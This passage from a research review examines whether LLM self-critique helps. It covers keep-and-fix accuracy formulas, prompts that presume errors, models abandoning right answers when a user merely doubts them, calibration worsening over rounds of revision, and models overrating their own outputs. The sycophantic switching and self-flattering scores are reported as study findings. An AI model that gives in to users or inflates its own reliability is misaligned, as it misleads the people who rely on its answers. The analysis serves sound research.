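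The answers that models withhold on open questions can be good when the information is in front of the model. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models on questions about medical reports. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led the models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. Their earlier answers to these questions averaged 0.701 for agreement with the reference, against 0.745 for the questions they continued to answer, a difference that could be due to chance. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as right, 76% of the newly withheld answers were right, and giving them would raise the total score as long as a wrong answer lost less than about 3 times what a right answer earned.

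After another change to the prompt, models declined 144 questions they had previously answered, and those earlier answers averaged 0.604. This change appears more selective largely because of one model, Ministral 3 14B, whose 22 answers averaged 0.083. The other 122 averaged about 0.70, almost the same as in the other comparison.

### From withheld answers to critique

None of these answers came from a critique. Kumaran's models gave theirs before abstaining was an option, Ling and colleagues forced a choice, and Şenol took the answers from a separate run. The figures therefore estimate how accurate the answers would be if a critique released every withheld answer unchanged. A critique might release only some of them, and those could be more or less accurate than average. It might also change an answer before releasing it.

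To do better than releasing every withheld answer, a critique would have to identify the abstentions where the withheld answer was right. A critique that relies only on the model's stated reasons for abstaining may have little basis for doing this. In the true-or-false experiment, the models attributed nearly all their abstentions to the question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions by models trained under different penalties for errors. Some abstentions avoided a mistake, and others withheld an answer that models trained with lower penalties often got right. The stated reasons were similar in both cases.

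## Does self-critique fix wrong answers or spoil right ones?

Self-critique fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Whether accuracy rises or falls overall depends mainly on how many of the first answers were right, whether the model can check them, and whether the prompt implies that they are wrong. Researchers have studied the effect of self-critique on answers much more than its effect on abstentions. The results matter for abstentions too, because a critique that doesn't separate the right answers a model has given from the wrong ones is unlikely to identify which withheld answers are right.

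### The keep-and-fix formula

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate two abilities that a single accuracy score combines. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *K* the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and *F* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Then

accuracy after critique = *aK* + (1 − *a*)*F*.

The table applies the formula to two models tested on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Lost and fixed answers are counted per 100 questions.

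| Model | First accuracy (*a*) | Kept (*K*) | Fixed (*F*) | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 5.9 | 13.0 | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 92.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers than Llama did, but it still lost accuracy because it had many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. A second attempt raises accuracy only if

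*a* < *F* / (*F* + 1 − *K*).

A tendency to revise that helps a weak model can harm a strong one. The limit is 88% for GPT-4 Turbo, below its first score, and 84% for Llama, well above its first score. With Llama's values of *K* and *F*, GPT-4 Turbo would have lost about 5 points instead of 1.5.

Strong models may also make errors that are harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. But Llama 3 70B fixed 48.1% of its GSM8K errors, slightly more than Llama 3 8B did.

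If an abstention scores zero, the formula treats it the same as a wrong answer. Replacing an abstention with a correct answer therefore counts as a fix, while replacing one with a wrong answer counts as no change, even though the model has gone from saying "I don't know" to making an error.

A high fix rate also doesn't prove that the model found its mistakes. Yang and colleagues' main prompt simply asked the question again, with no request for a critique. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, and its second answer is a fresh draw that ignores the first. It will keep 80% of its right answers and fix 80% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy will stay at 80%. More generally, if the chance of a right answer to question *i* is *p*<sub>i</sub>, fresh draws are expected to fix and spoil the same share of answers:

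average of (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)*p*<sub>i</sub> = average of *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>).

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had the open model Phi-4-reasoning-plus revise its answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems. The model fixed 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones.

### The debate over self-correction

Early work was optimistic about self-critique. In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model writes feedback on its own output and revises it over several rounds. But later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks unless they had outside information about whether their answers were right.

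Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some of the reported gains relied on the answer key. If a program uses the key to stop revising once an answer is right, *K* is 100% by design and accuracy can't fall. A user asking for a computer scientist's birthday can't use this method because they don't have the key.

Results differ partly because the first answers differ in accuracy, as the keep-and-fix formula shows. *Confidence Matters* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that question difficulty matters too. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each of 100 GSM8K questions repeatedly and separated the 87 on which its answers agreed from the 13 on which they varied. They then told the model that its answer contained problems and asked it to find them and improve the answer. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 39.2% on the 13 questions with varying answers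 but fell from 82.8% to 77.4% on the other 87. Overall, it fell from 75.6% to 72.4%.

Critiquing only the unstable answers would have raised the total to 77.1%. That gain is small given that it requires answering every question several times, but it suggests that critique works better when a separate method is used to choose which answers to critique.

### "If-or-Else" and prompts that presume an error

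Li and colleagues then looked for a way to limit critique to uncertain answers with less computation. In their *If-or-Else* prompt, they tell the model to keep its answer if it is very confident and otherwise to update it. If the answer changes, they can add a further prompt that points out the two different answers and requests the best one. They compared this method with an earlier critique prompt from Jie Huang and colleagues, which begins with the premise that the answer has problems. The table gives average accuracy over five tests of arithmetic, factual questions, sports knowledge and letter puzzles.

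| Model | First answer | Critique presuming errors | If-or-Else | If-or-Else with final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.3% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 67.9% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Medium | 74.8% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Every model's average score fell when the prompt presumed an error, and Mistral Medium's fell by 17 points. The If-or-Else prompt produced small average gains but lowered some scores on individual tests. For example, the later GPT-3.5 fell from 41.3% to 38.7% on the letter puzzles.

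The comparison lacks a prompt that just asks the question again. Yang and colleagues included one in their tests of Llama 3 8B, along with a confidence prompt inspired by If-or-Else and a critique prompt inspired by the one that presumes errors. Each table cell gives the share of right answers kept, the share of wrong answers fixed, and the final accuracy calculated from the formula. MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper lists the critique prompt's fix rate on MMLU as 26%, but its average over the three tests implies 36%, so the table uses 36%.

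| Test and first accuracy | Ask again | Confidence prompt | Critique prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 71.0% | 92% / 45% / 78% | 94% / 33% / 76% | 78% / 48% / 69% |
| MMLU, 62.2% | 95% / 13% / 64% | 99% / 2% / 62% | 71% / 36% / 58% |
| BoolQ, 62.3% | 86% / 30% / 65% | 96% / 9% / 63% | 55% / 62% / 58% |

Asking again gave the highest accuracy on all three tests. The If-or-Else confidence prompt protected right answers mostly by making the model change fewer answers, so it also left more errors in place. The critique prompt fixed more errors but spoiled too many right answers. On BoolQ, the model abandoned 45% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, so its changes were only weakly related to whether an answer was wrong. These results cover one small model from 2024, but there the advantage of If-or-Else over the critique prompt seems to come from spoiling fewer right answers.

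Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, ran the If-or-Else procedure on 400 GSM8K problems with two newer models and found no gain. Qwen3.5-4B went from 81.8% to 81.5% and stayed there after the final choice. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 89.5% to 85.5%, then recovered to 88.2%. Part of the loss occurred because the scoring program misread some replies. The prompt asks for the answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings. Among the answers that the program could read both times, the net change was zero for the 4B model and a gain of half a point for the 9B model. OpenAI has retired the GPT-3.5 version that had the largest average gain in the original study, so nobody can repeat that test exactly.

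A separate program can also decide when to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to do this using features of the first answer, including measures of confidence. Revising every BoolQ answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But Zhang treats these results as exploratory, because the surviving records don't show for every result that the classifier was tested on different questions from those used to build it. The method also needs labeled examples, which ordinary users don't have.

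### "Are you sure?" and other challenges

The question "Are you sure?" implies that the answer may be wrong without identifying an error. Laban and colleagues found that asking it once could change many answers, as Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Flips?* A neutral request to double-check is less leading but can still lower accuracy. Zhang tried five instructions on BoolQ with 11 open models, keeping their first answers fixed. The neutral instruction told the model to check its answer for consistency and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pushed the model to keep its answer, and two pushed it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. When the pressure to switch was stronger, the additional right answers spoiled outnumbered the additional wrong answers fixed.

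Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a conversation containing a question, the model's answer, a line from the user and a request to answer again. The control omitted only the user's line. The questions asked whether a narrator's action in a short story was morally wrong, so the experiment measured changes in judgement rather than accuracy.

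A mild challenge that offered no opposing view raised the rate of changed answers by 21.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 4.7 for GPT-5 mini. When the user instead stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, the rate rose over the control by 38.1 points for GPT-5 mini, 13.1 for Haiku 4.5 and 2.9 for Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 5's rate changed very little under either type of pressure. Across ten models, the rankings under the two types were almost uncorrelated, so a model that keeps its answer when a user disagrees may still change it when the user only expresses doubt.

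### Changes that would have happened anyway

Models change some of their answers even when nobody challenges them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this as a control for a study of debate between copies of GPT-4o, using the 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond. When shown its previous answers, the model changed 8.8% of them if asked to answer again and 16.7% if asked to reconsider. About half the changes after "reconsider" might therefore have occurred with the neutral wording, and the word itself accounts for the rest.

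Both rates are lower than 22.4%, the share of answer pairs that differed when GPT-4o answered the same questions three times without seeing an earlier answer. Seeing its previous answer seems to have made the model more consistent, even when the prompt asked it to reconsider.

Hao and colleagues also had GPT-4o reconsider 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which five copies of the model had initially disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their 5,200 answers without seeing one another's responses. Of those 1,923 changes, 727 fixed an error, 452 spoiled a right answer and 744 replaced one wrong answer with another. The copies thus kept about 76% of their right answers and fixed about 22% of their wrong ones, raising accuracy from 36.9% to 42.2%. However, the researchers had selected questions on which the model was unstable, where a second attempt has the most errors to fix. Models also differ widely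 in how often they change their answers. On the MMLU-Pro questions where their own copies had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

When models change their answers, many of the changes are returns to their usual answer. Huang and Zhang asked each model to judge every moral story 21 separate times. For stories where the judgements varied, they then put one of the model's less common answers into the conversation. When the user stated the opposite view with fair confidence, the rate of switching back to the usual answer rose by 33 to 77 percentage points over the control in nine of ten models. The content of the user's message made little difference. Most of these switches only undid an unusual first answer, so it would be misleading to count them as deference to the user.

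The same thing can happen on factual questions. If a model usually gives the right date but happens to give a wrong one, any second attempt may restore the right date, which then looks like an effect of the critique. If the model's usual answer is wrong, a second attempt is likely to replace a first answer that was right by chance.

Formatting can produce another kind of false correction. Scoring programs usually count an answer as wrong if they can't find it in the text, for example because the model reached its length limit before stating it. If the revision states the answer clearly, the program records a fix although the model may have reached the same answer before. Chen and colleagues divide the change in accuracy into three parts:

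total change = change among answers readable both times + gain from newly readable answers − loss from newly unreadable answers.

For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, revision appeared to raise accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, but 13.8 of those points came from answers that had been unreadable before revision. When the researchers made the model end each of the original texts with a letter, every answer was readable and the gain shrank to 5.3 points. That remaining gain could be a real improvement or an effect of asking for the letter. For Tencent's much larger Hy3, newly readable answers accounted for the entire apparent gain of 27.5 points on MMLU. Almost half of Hy3's first answers were unreadable, however, so we can infer little about its reasoning from that test.

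This problem probably also affects Zhang's largest GSM8K gains. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after revision, despite losing 19% of its right answers, but its starting score is implausibly low. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 21.7% in Zhang's test, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 91.9% for the same model. Limits on answer length or other details of the setup may have caused many of the errors that revision then fixed. On BoolQ, which needs only a yes or no, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models.

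When Chen and colleagues looked only at readable answers, the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed between 7% and 20% of them on five of six tests and lost 2 to 5 points of accuracy on each of the five. The larger models rarely changed a readable answer on most tests. The main exception was TriviaQA, whose short factual questions are the closest to the birthday example. Self-critique helped a little there, but most of the changes didn't improve accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model changed 11% of its readable answers and gained 3.0 points, while the 9-billion-parameter model changed 19% and gained only 0.7.

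### When the answer can be checked

Critique has worked best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stav and colleagues tested five models on several tasks, including SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding such values can take a long search, but a model can check a proposed solution one clause at a time. The table gives results for two of the models. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and the Humanity's Last Exam questions are multiple-choice. The kept and fixed rates are calculated from the paper's counts.

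| Test and model | First accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 100% | 74% | 94% |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BBEH open-ended, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 76% | 14% | 32% |
| BBEH open-ended, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 99% | 9% | 82% |
| BBEH multiple-choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 62% | 20% | 35% |
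| BBEH multiple-choice, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84% | 97% | 25% | 85% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 23% | 12% | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 73% | 16% | 35% |

On SAT problems, neither model abandoned any right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers, and its score rose slightly only because it started with so few. Its second answers look more like new guesses than corrections. Gemini gained about one point on each of the last three tests, but only its gain on the open-ended BBEH problems was statistically significant.

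The average gain tended to be larger on BBEH tasks that two judge models rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Tasks that need little reasoning and offer little to check, such as recommending a film, showed almost no gain or a loss. A recalled birthday is also hard to check, because the model has no rule or calculation to test the date against.

Stav and colleagues compared the revised answers only with the first ones, so the gains could come from the second attempt rather than the critique. This happened in Sun's TruthfulQA experiment, where rewriting without a critique did equally well. Stav and colleagues' largest gains, on SAT, came from a prompt that had the model revisit its answer without writing a separate critique. Those gains are clearer evidence for giving the model another chance to check its work than for critique itself.

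In the arithmetic part of Huang and Zhang's study, models could respond very differently to the same kind of challenge. The models had to follow two counters through several rounds of changes and judge whether one had passed a threshold. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies. Most of the politely worded challenges raised that share to between 70% and 91%, and at least 85% of the recalculated replies ended with the right answer. After a mild challenge, it abandoned wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones.

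Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new calculation. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Sonnet was correcting itself while Haiku was giving in to the user, but a count of changed answers would make both models look easy to influence.

### Arguments against a model's own answer

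A written critique can do harm if it argues persuasively for the wrong answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested this with seven models on 2,052 MMLU questions. In one session, they instructed a model to argue for a wrong option. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, it then read the argument and answered again.

Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%. Telling the models that they had written the argument themselves raised the abandonment rate by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. On average, a one-sentence argument led models to abandon almost as many right answers as a ten-sentence one.

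These rates don't predict how often ordinary self-critique spoils right answers, because a model critiquing itself isn't usually told to defend a particular error. The experiment also left out questions that the models first got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often self-critique fixes wrong answers. But it identifies a risk that a model asked to find problems with a right answer will invent a plausible objection and then accept it, especially when it recognises the text as its own.

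Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tried to train models to judge such objections. During training, a model answers a question and then, in a separate context, writes the strongest case it can against that answer. It then decides whether the opposing answer is right and gives a final answer. The training rewards right answers and correct decisions about the objection, and penalises giving up a right answer or rejecting a valid correction.

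The researchers then tested the models against objections from 17 sources, including much stronger models. The table gives the share of cases that ended with the right answer, separately for cases where only the model was right at first and cases where only its challenger was. The last column is the odds that the model keeps its answer when it is right, divided by the odds that it keeps its answer when the challenger is right. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model is equally likely to keep its answer in both situations.

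| Model | Held when right | Yielded when challenger was right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% | 10.6 |

Both models became much less likely to change their answers when challenged, so they missed many valid corrections. They also became better at telling good objections from bad ones, as the higher odds ratios show. For Qwen, this change raises accuracy as long as there are at least 87 cases where the model is right for every 100 where the challenger is right. It could lower accuracy when the challenger is usually better informed than the model.

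Prompting the untrained Qwen model to reflect on its answer had almost no effect. On nine public tests, it ended with the right answer after a challenge 50.0% of the time without the reflection prompt and 50.1% with it. Training raised this to 55.9%. Training with objections unrelated to the answer produced a gain of 2.7 points instead of 5.9, so more than half the benefit seems to depend on the objections' content. Training with a larger model's objections worked no better than training with the model's own.

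## Does self-critique raise confidence without raising accuracy?

Self-critique can raise a model's confidence while its accuracy stays flat or falls, but this doesn't happen in every model. Over repeated rounds of critique, a Qwen model became more confident and a Llama model became less confident. Two reasoning models became better calibrated when prompted to look for flaws in their own reasoning. A model could mislead a user by giving a scientist's birthday as 14 March with 70% confidence, then repeating it with 90% confidence after a critique, even though the date is no more likely to be right.

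A rise in calibration error doesn't prove that confidence went up. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so

change in confidence = change in accuracy + change in calibration error.

If accuracy falls by 5 points and calibration error rises by 5, average confidence hasn't changed at all.

### Several rounds of revision

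*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked calibration in two small open models, Llama 2 7B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Llama 8B. The models answered MMLU exam questions, then repeatedly wrote feedback on their answers and revised them. In other versions, the model reasoned for up to 128 or 512 tokens first, or the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of self-correction. They measured confidence from token probabilities, so the study doesn't show how confident the models would have told a user they were.

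Calibration error tended to grow with each round. By the fifth round, high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first. With the plain prompt, Llama 2's accuracy also generally declined, so part of its growing calibration error came from lost accuracy. The DeepSeek model's accuracy dipped and then improved, yet its calibration was no better after five rounds and seemed to get worse, which is closer to a rise in confidence without good reason.

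The reported calibration errors are large enough to warrant some caution. Huang and colleagues describe Llama 2's error as staying under 0.7 and the DeepSeek model's as higher. An overconfident model can reach 0.7 only if at most 30% of its answers are right, which is barely better than guessing on a four-option test. A fault in reading the answers or their probabilities could produce such numbers. The study also has no control in which the models answered again without writing feedback, so answering a second time may itself have caused the trend.

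The researchers then tried to repair the confidence with *temperature scaling*. A model computes a score *z* for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number *τ* before the conversion:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*τ*)

A value of *τ* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. For example, setting *τ* to 2 changes probabilities of 95% and 5% to about 81% and 19%. The adjustment lowers confidence without changing the favoured answer. In this study, a small extra network chose *τ* for each task.

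Huang and colleagues calibrated the models once before self-improvement, once after it, or in every round. They write in their abstract that calibrating in every round worked best, but their detailed results and conclusion favour a single calibration at the end. Calibrating in every round left the calibration error fairly high, and for Llama 2 it was much higher than with self-improvement alone. Llama 2 was more accurate with this schedule than with the other two, though its accuracy still declined over the rounds. Calibration was probably poor because each revision shifts the model's confidence, so an earlier correction no longer fits.

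### Asking a model to correct its confidence

A critique prompt can be used to revise a model's confidence as well as its answer. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models to reconsider the question and their earlier reasoning, look for ambiguities and overlooked points, and give a refined answer with a new confidence score. The prompt included an instruction to lower the score if unsure.

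The table gives results for two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Qwen. ComparisonQA contains multiple-choice factual questions, StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and MATH-Perturb consists of altered competition math problems. The "trained" columns show results with the remedy that the researchers developed after finding self-critique disappointing.

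| Test and model | Accuracy: first | Accuracy: critique | Accuracy: trained | ECE: first | ECE: critique | ECE: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComparisonQA, Qwen | 69.7% | 68.4% | 70.0% | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| ComparisonQA, DeepSeek | 52.4% | 52.3% | 52.6% | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen | 65.1% | 62.9% | 69.0% | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 |
| StrategyQA, DeepSeek | 58.5% | 57.6% | 66.8% | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.176 |
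| MATH-Perturb, Qwen | 37.8% | 37.4% | 40.0% | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 |
| MATH-Perturb, DeepSeek | 65.1% | 65.1% | 69.1% | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.432 |

Self-critique didn't raise accuracy in any of the six comparisons, and calibration error rose in all of them, though twice by only 0.001. The clearest case is Qwen on ComparisonQA, where calibration error rose by 4.3 points and accuracy fell by 1.3. If Qwen was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose by about 3 points, from 89% to 92%. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, barely moved, from 0.628 to 0.630.

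The changes on the other two tests are less certain. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 230 questions, so Qwen's 2.2-point drop on StrategyQA amounts to only five answers.

Overconfidence alone can't explain the DeepSeek model's result on MATH-Perturb. With 65% of its answers right, overconfidence could account for a calibration error of at most 0.35, and only if the model gave every answer 100% confidence. The rest of its error, at least 0.13 before the critique and 0.17 after it, must come from answers with too little confidence. Its AUROC was only 0.27, so right answers usually had lower confidence than wrong ones. Either the model's confidence ratings were very unusual on these problems, or the scoring program misread some of its ratings or answers.

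In a separate run, the models rated their uncertainty about the question instead of their confidence in the answer. After a critique, Qwen's accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 64.6% to 67.3%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.283 to 0.308. Confidence can therefore rise faster than accuracy even when a critique improves accuracy.

The researchers also ran five rounds of critique with four models on six tests, showing each model all its earlier answers. On average, calibration got worse on factual questions and slightly better in mathematics, while accuracy did not improve notably. Qwen became more confident and less uncertain over the rounds, while Llama did the opposite on all three tests whose scores the paper plots. The two DeepSeek reasoning models mostly held steady. Repeated critique seems to strengthen a model's existing tendency toward confidence or doubt.

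### Looking for flaws without changing the answer

In these experiments, the models could change both their answers and their confidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues kept the answer fixed in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025). A reasoning model answered a question and rated its confidence. A model then read the reasoning and rated how likely the answer was to be right, but couldn't change it. Accuracy therefore stayed the same, so any change in calibration had to come from the confidence ratings.

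The researchers wrote three versions of the second prompt. The mildest asked the model to reason about its uncertainty. A stricter version told it to find flaws in the earlier reasoning, and the strictest also hid the earlier confidence rating. The more critical prompts improved calibration in models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration got worse.

The improvement doesn't prove that the models found real flaws. All the models tended to be overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. A prompt that lowers every rating by 10 points will reduce such a model's calibration error even if the model has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. AUROC would help distinguish a uniform drop in confidence from better recognition of wrong answers, because subtracting the same amount from every rating leaves it unchanged, but Mei and colleagues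 measured only calibration error. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found only limited gains in calibration from prompting a model to reason about its own confidence.

The wording of the second prompt still matters. Asking the model to improve its answer encourages it to produce something it can present as better, while asking it to find flaws in the original and rate it gives it a reason to lower its confidence. Asking for flaws and a rating looks safer for someone who only wants to know whether to trust a birthday, though no one seems to have compared the two prompts directly.

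### Training on critiques written with the answer

Zong and colleagues called their remedy CritiCal. It replaces the model's own critique with training on critiques by a teacher model, GPT-4o, which can see the right answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. The smaller model answers 2,000 training questions and states its confidence in each answer.
2. GPT-4o compares each response with a reference answer or solution and explains whether the confidence was too high, too low or about right.
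3. The researchers train the smaller model to write that critique when it sees the question, its own answer and its stated confidence.

In one example, the smaller model had to decide whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. It answered no with 50% confidence, but the reference answer was yes, and GPT-4o suggested a confidence of about 20%. That suggestion partly reflects hindsight, because a well-calibrated model should be wrong on half of the questions it answers with 50% confidence, and one wrong answer doesn't show that 50% was too high. The critiques can still help if the model learns from many of them which kinds of reasoning tend to lead to errors.

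CritiCal worked best on StrategyQA, where it lowered calibration error from 0.261 to 0.176 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.226 to 0.179 for Qwen. Nearly all of this improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose by 8.3 points for the DeepSeek model and 3.9 for Qwen. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell by less than a point. Confidence also became somewhat more informative, with AUROC rising from 0.559 to 0.630 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.612 to 0.644 for Qwen.

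A simpler method gave part of the benefit. The researchers trained the models to state 80% confidence when their answer was right and 20% when it was wrong, with no written critique. This lowered Qwen's calibration error on StrategyQA to 0.193, close to CritiCal's 0.179, but it lowered the DeepSeek model's only to 0.235. Neither method made much difference on ComparisonQA, whose single-fact questions leave little reasoning to criticise.

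The training carried over to other material. After training on StrategyQA, Qwen had a calibration error of 0.571 on MATH-Perturb, lower than the 0.588 it reached after training on mathematics. Zong and colleagues also report that the trained DeepSeek model was better calibrated on MATH-Perturb than its teacher, GPT-4o (0.432 against 0.526), but this was already true before training. On the other two tests, GPT-4o remained much better calibrated than either student.

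### Do models favour their own answers?

One proposed cause of growing confidence is that models overrate their own output, so they score a revision as better even when it is not. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this *self-bias* as the average gap between a model's score for its own text and the text's actual quality. They had six models translate text, write sentences from required words and solve maths problems, with up to ten rounds of feedback and revision.

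In one of the translation examples, the Yoruba source describes four-month-old mice that no longer have diabetes. GPT-4 translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed it. A human rater and GPT-4 both scored the translation −11, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). After two revisions, GPT-4 still wrote that the rats had developed diabetes, and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave itself a 0.

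A human rater scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth. The human scores showed no measurable improvement, but GPT-4's average overrating grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The texts did become more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic measure, so the models may have scored better style as better translation.

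But the procedure could inflate the scores by itself. It kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the score could never fall. Even a judge whose errors were random would tend to overrate the text it kept, because it would be more likely to keep versions it had overrated. The same study has evidence of this effect. When Llama 2 7B picked the best of several separate translations by its own score, without revising any of them, its overrating grew from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

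Selection can't explain why the models overrated their first translations, and a further test suggests that style plays a part. Xu and colleagues took translations from a different system, which GPT-4 and Gemini had scored too harshly, and had each model paraphrase them. The paraphrases were worse translations, but the models scored them higher. Feedback from a separate program with access to the reference translation reduced the bias and improved the translations.

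#### Separating ownership from repetition

A model might also become more confident because an earlier answer is in the conversation, regardless of who wrote it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), using two-option questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B chose an answer, then received a second prompt that either showed that answer or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another model.

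When the second prompt contained no advice, it gave the model no new information, whether the model's first answer was hidden or visible. With that answer hidden, the model's token-probability confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, but with it visible, confidence was about 21 points too high and the model never changed its answer. Across all the advice conditions, the model changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden.

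Three further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- **Copying.** The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.
- **Text in the prompt.** A visible answer might outweigh knowledge that the model has to recall. The researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that recall played no part. Seeing its own answer still reduced changes from 33.2% to 17.2%.
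- **Ownership.** The researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

The ownership test is the best evidence against mere repetition, because the model no longer stuck to the answer when it was attributed to another model, even though it was just as visible. Favoring its own earlier answer is a strange way for a model to weigh evidence, since only another model's answer can add independent information.

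Other evidence suggests that telling a model it wrote an answer has little effect by itself. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) showed models identical answers attributed to the model itself, another model or nobody in particular. Across 40 model versions, the "own" label raised the average reliability rating by only 0.105 on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. In a matched test with 34 versions, the models corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the errors were too easy to reveal any reluctance to correct their own work.

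The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Kumaran and colleagues used hard questions and token probabilities, and showed the model its answer as its own earlier turn in a conversation. Satla and Nagaraj added a line about the author and asked for a rating. Real self-critique is closer to the first setup, but it also involves asking the model to look for problems, which could counteract any tendency to stick with its answer.

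When Gemma's answer was hidden and the invented adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence changed about 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. Agreement changed its confidence by about the right amount. During self-critique, a model may gain confidence from seeing its own answer and lose confidence from reading an objection. The balance could differ between models, which might be why Qwen's confidence rose over the rounds and Llama's fell. However, self-preference can't be the only influence, because both critical and approving remarks can raise a model's stated confidence.

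### What unwarranted certainty does to readers

A confident wrong answer does more damage if it stops people from recognising what they don't know. Three studies tested how people respond to AI answers, stated confidence and refusals. None used critique prompts, so they can show only how a converted or overconfident answer might affect a reader.

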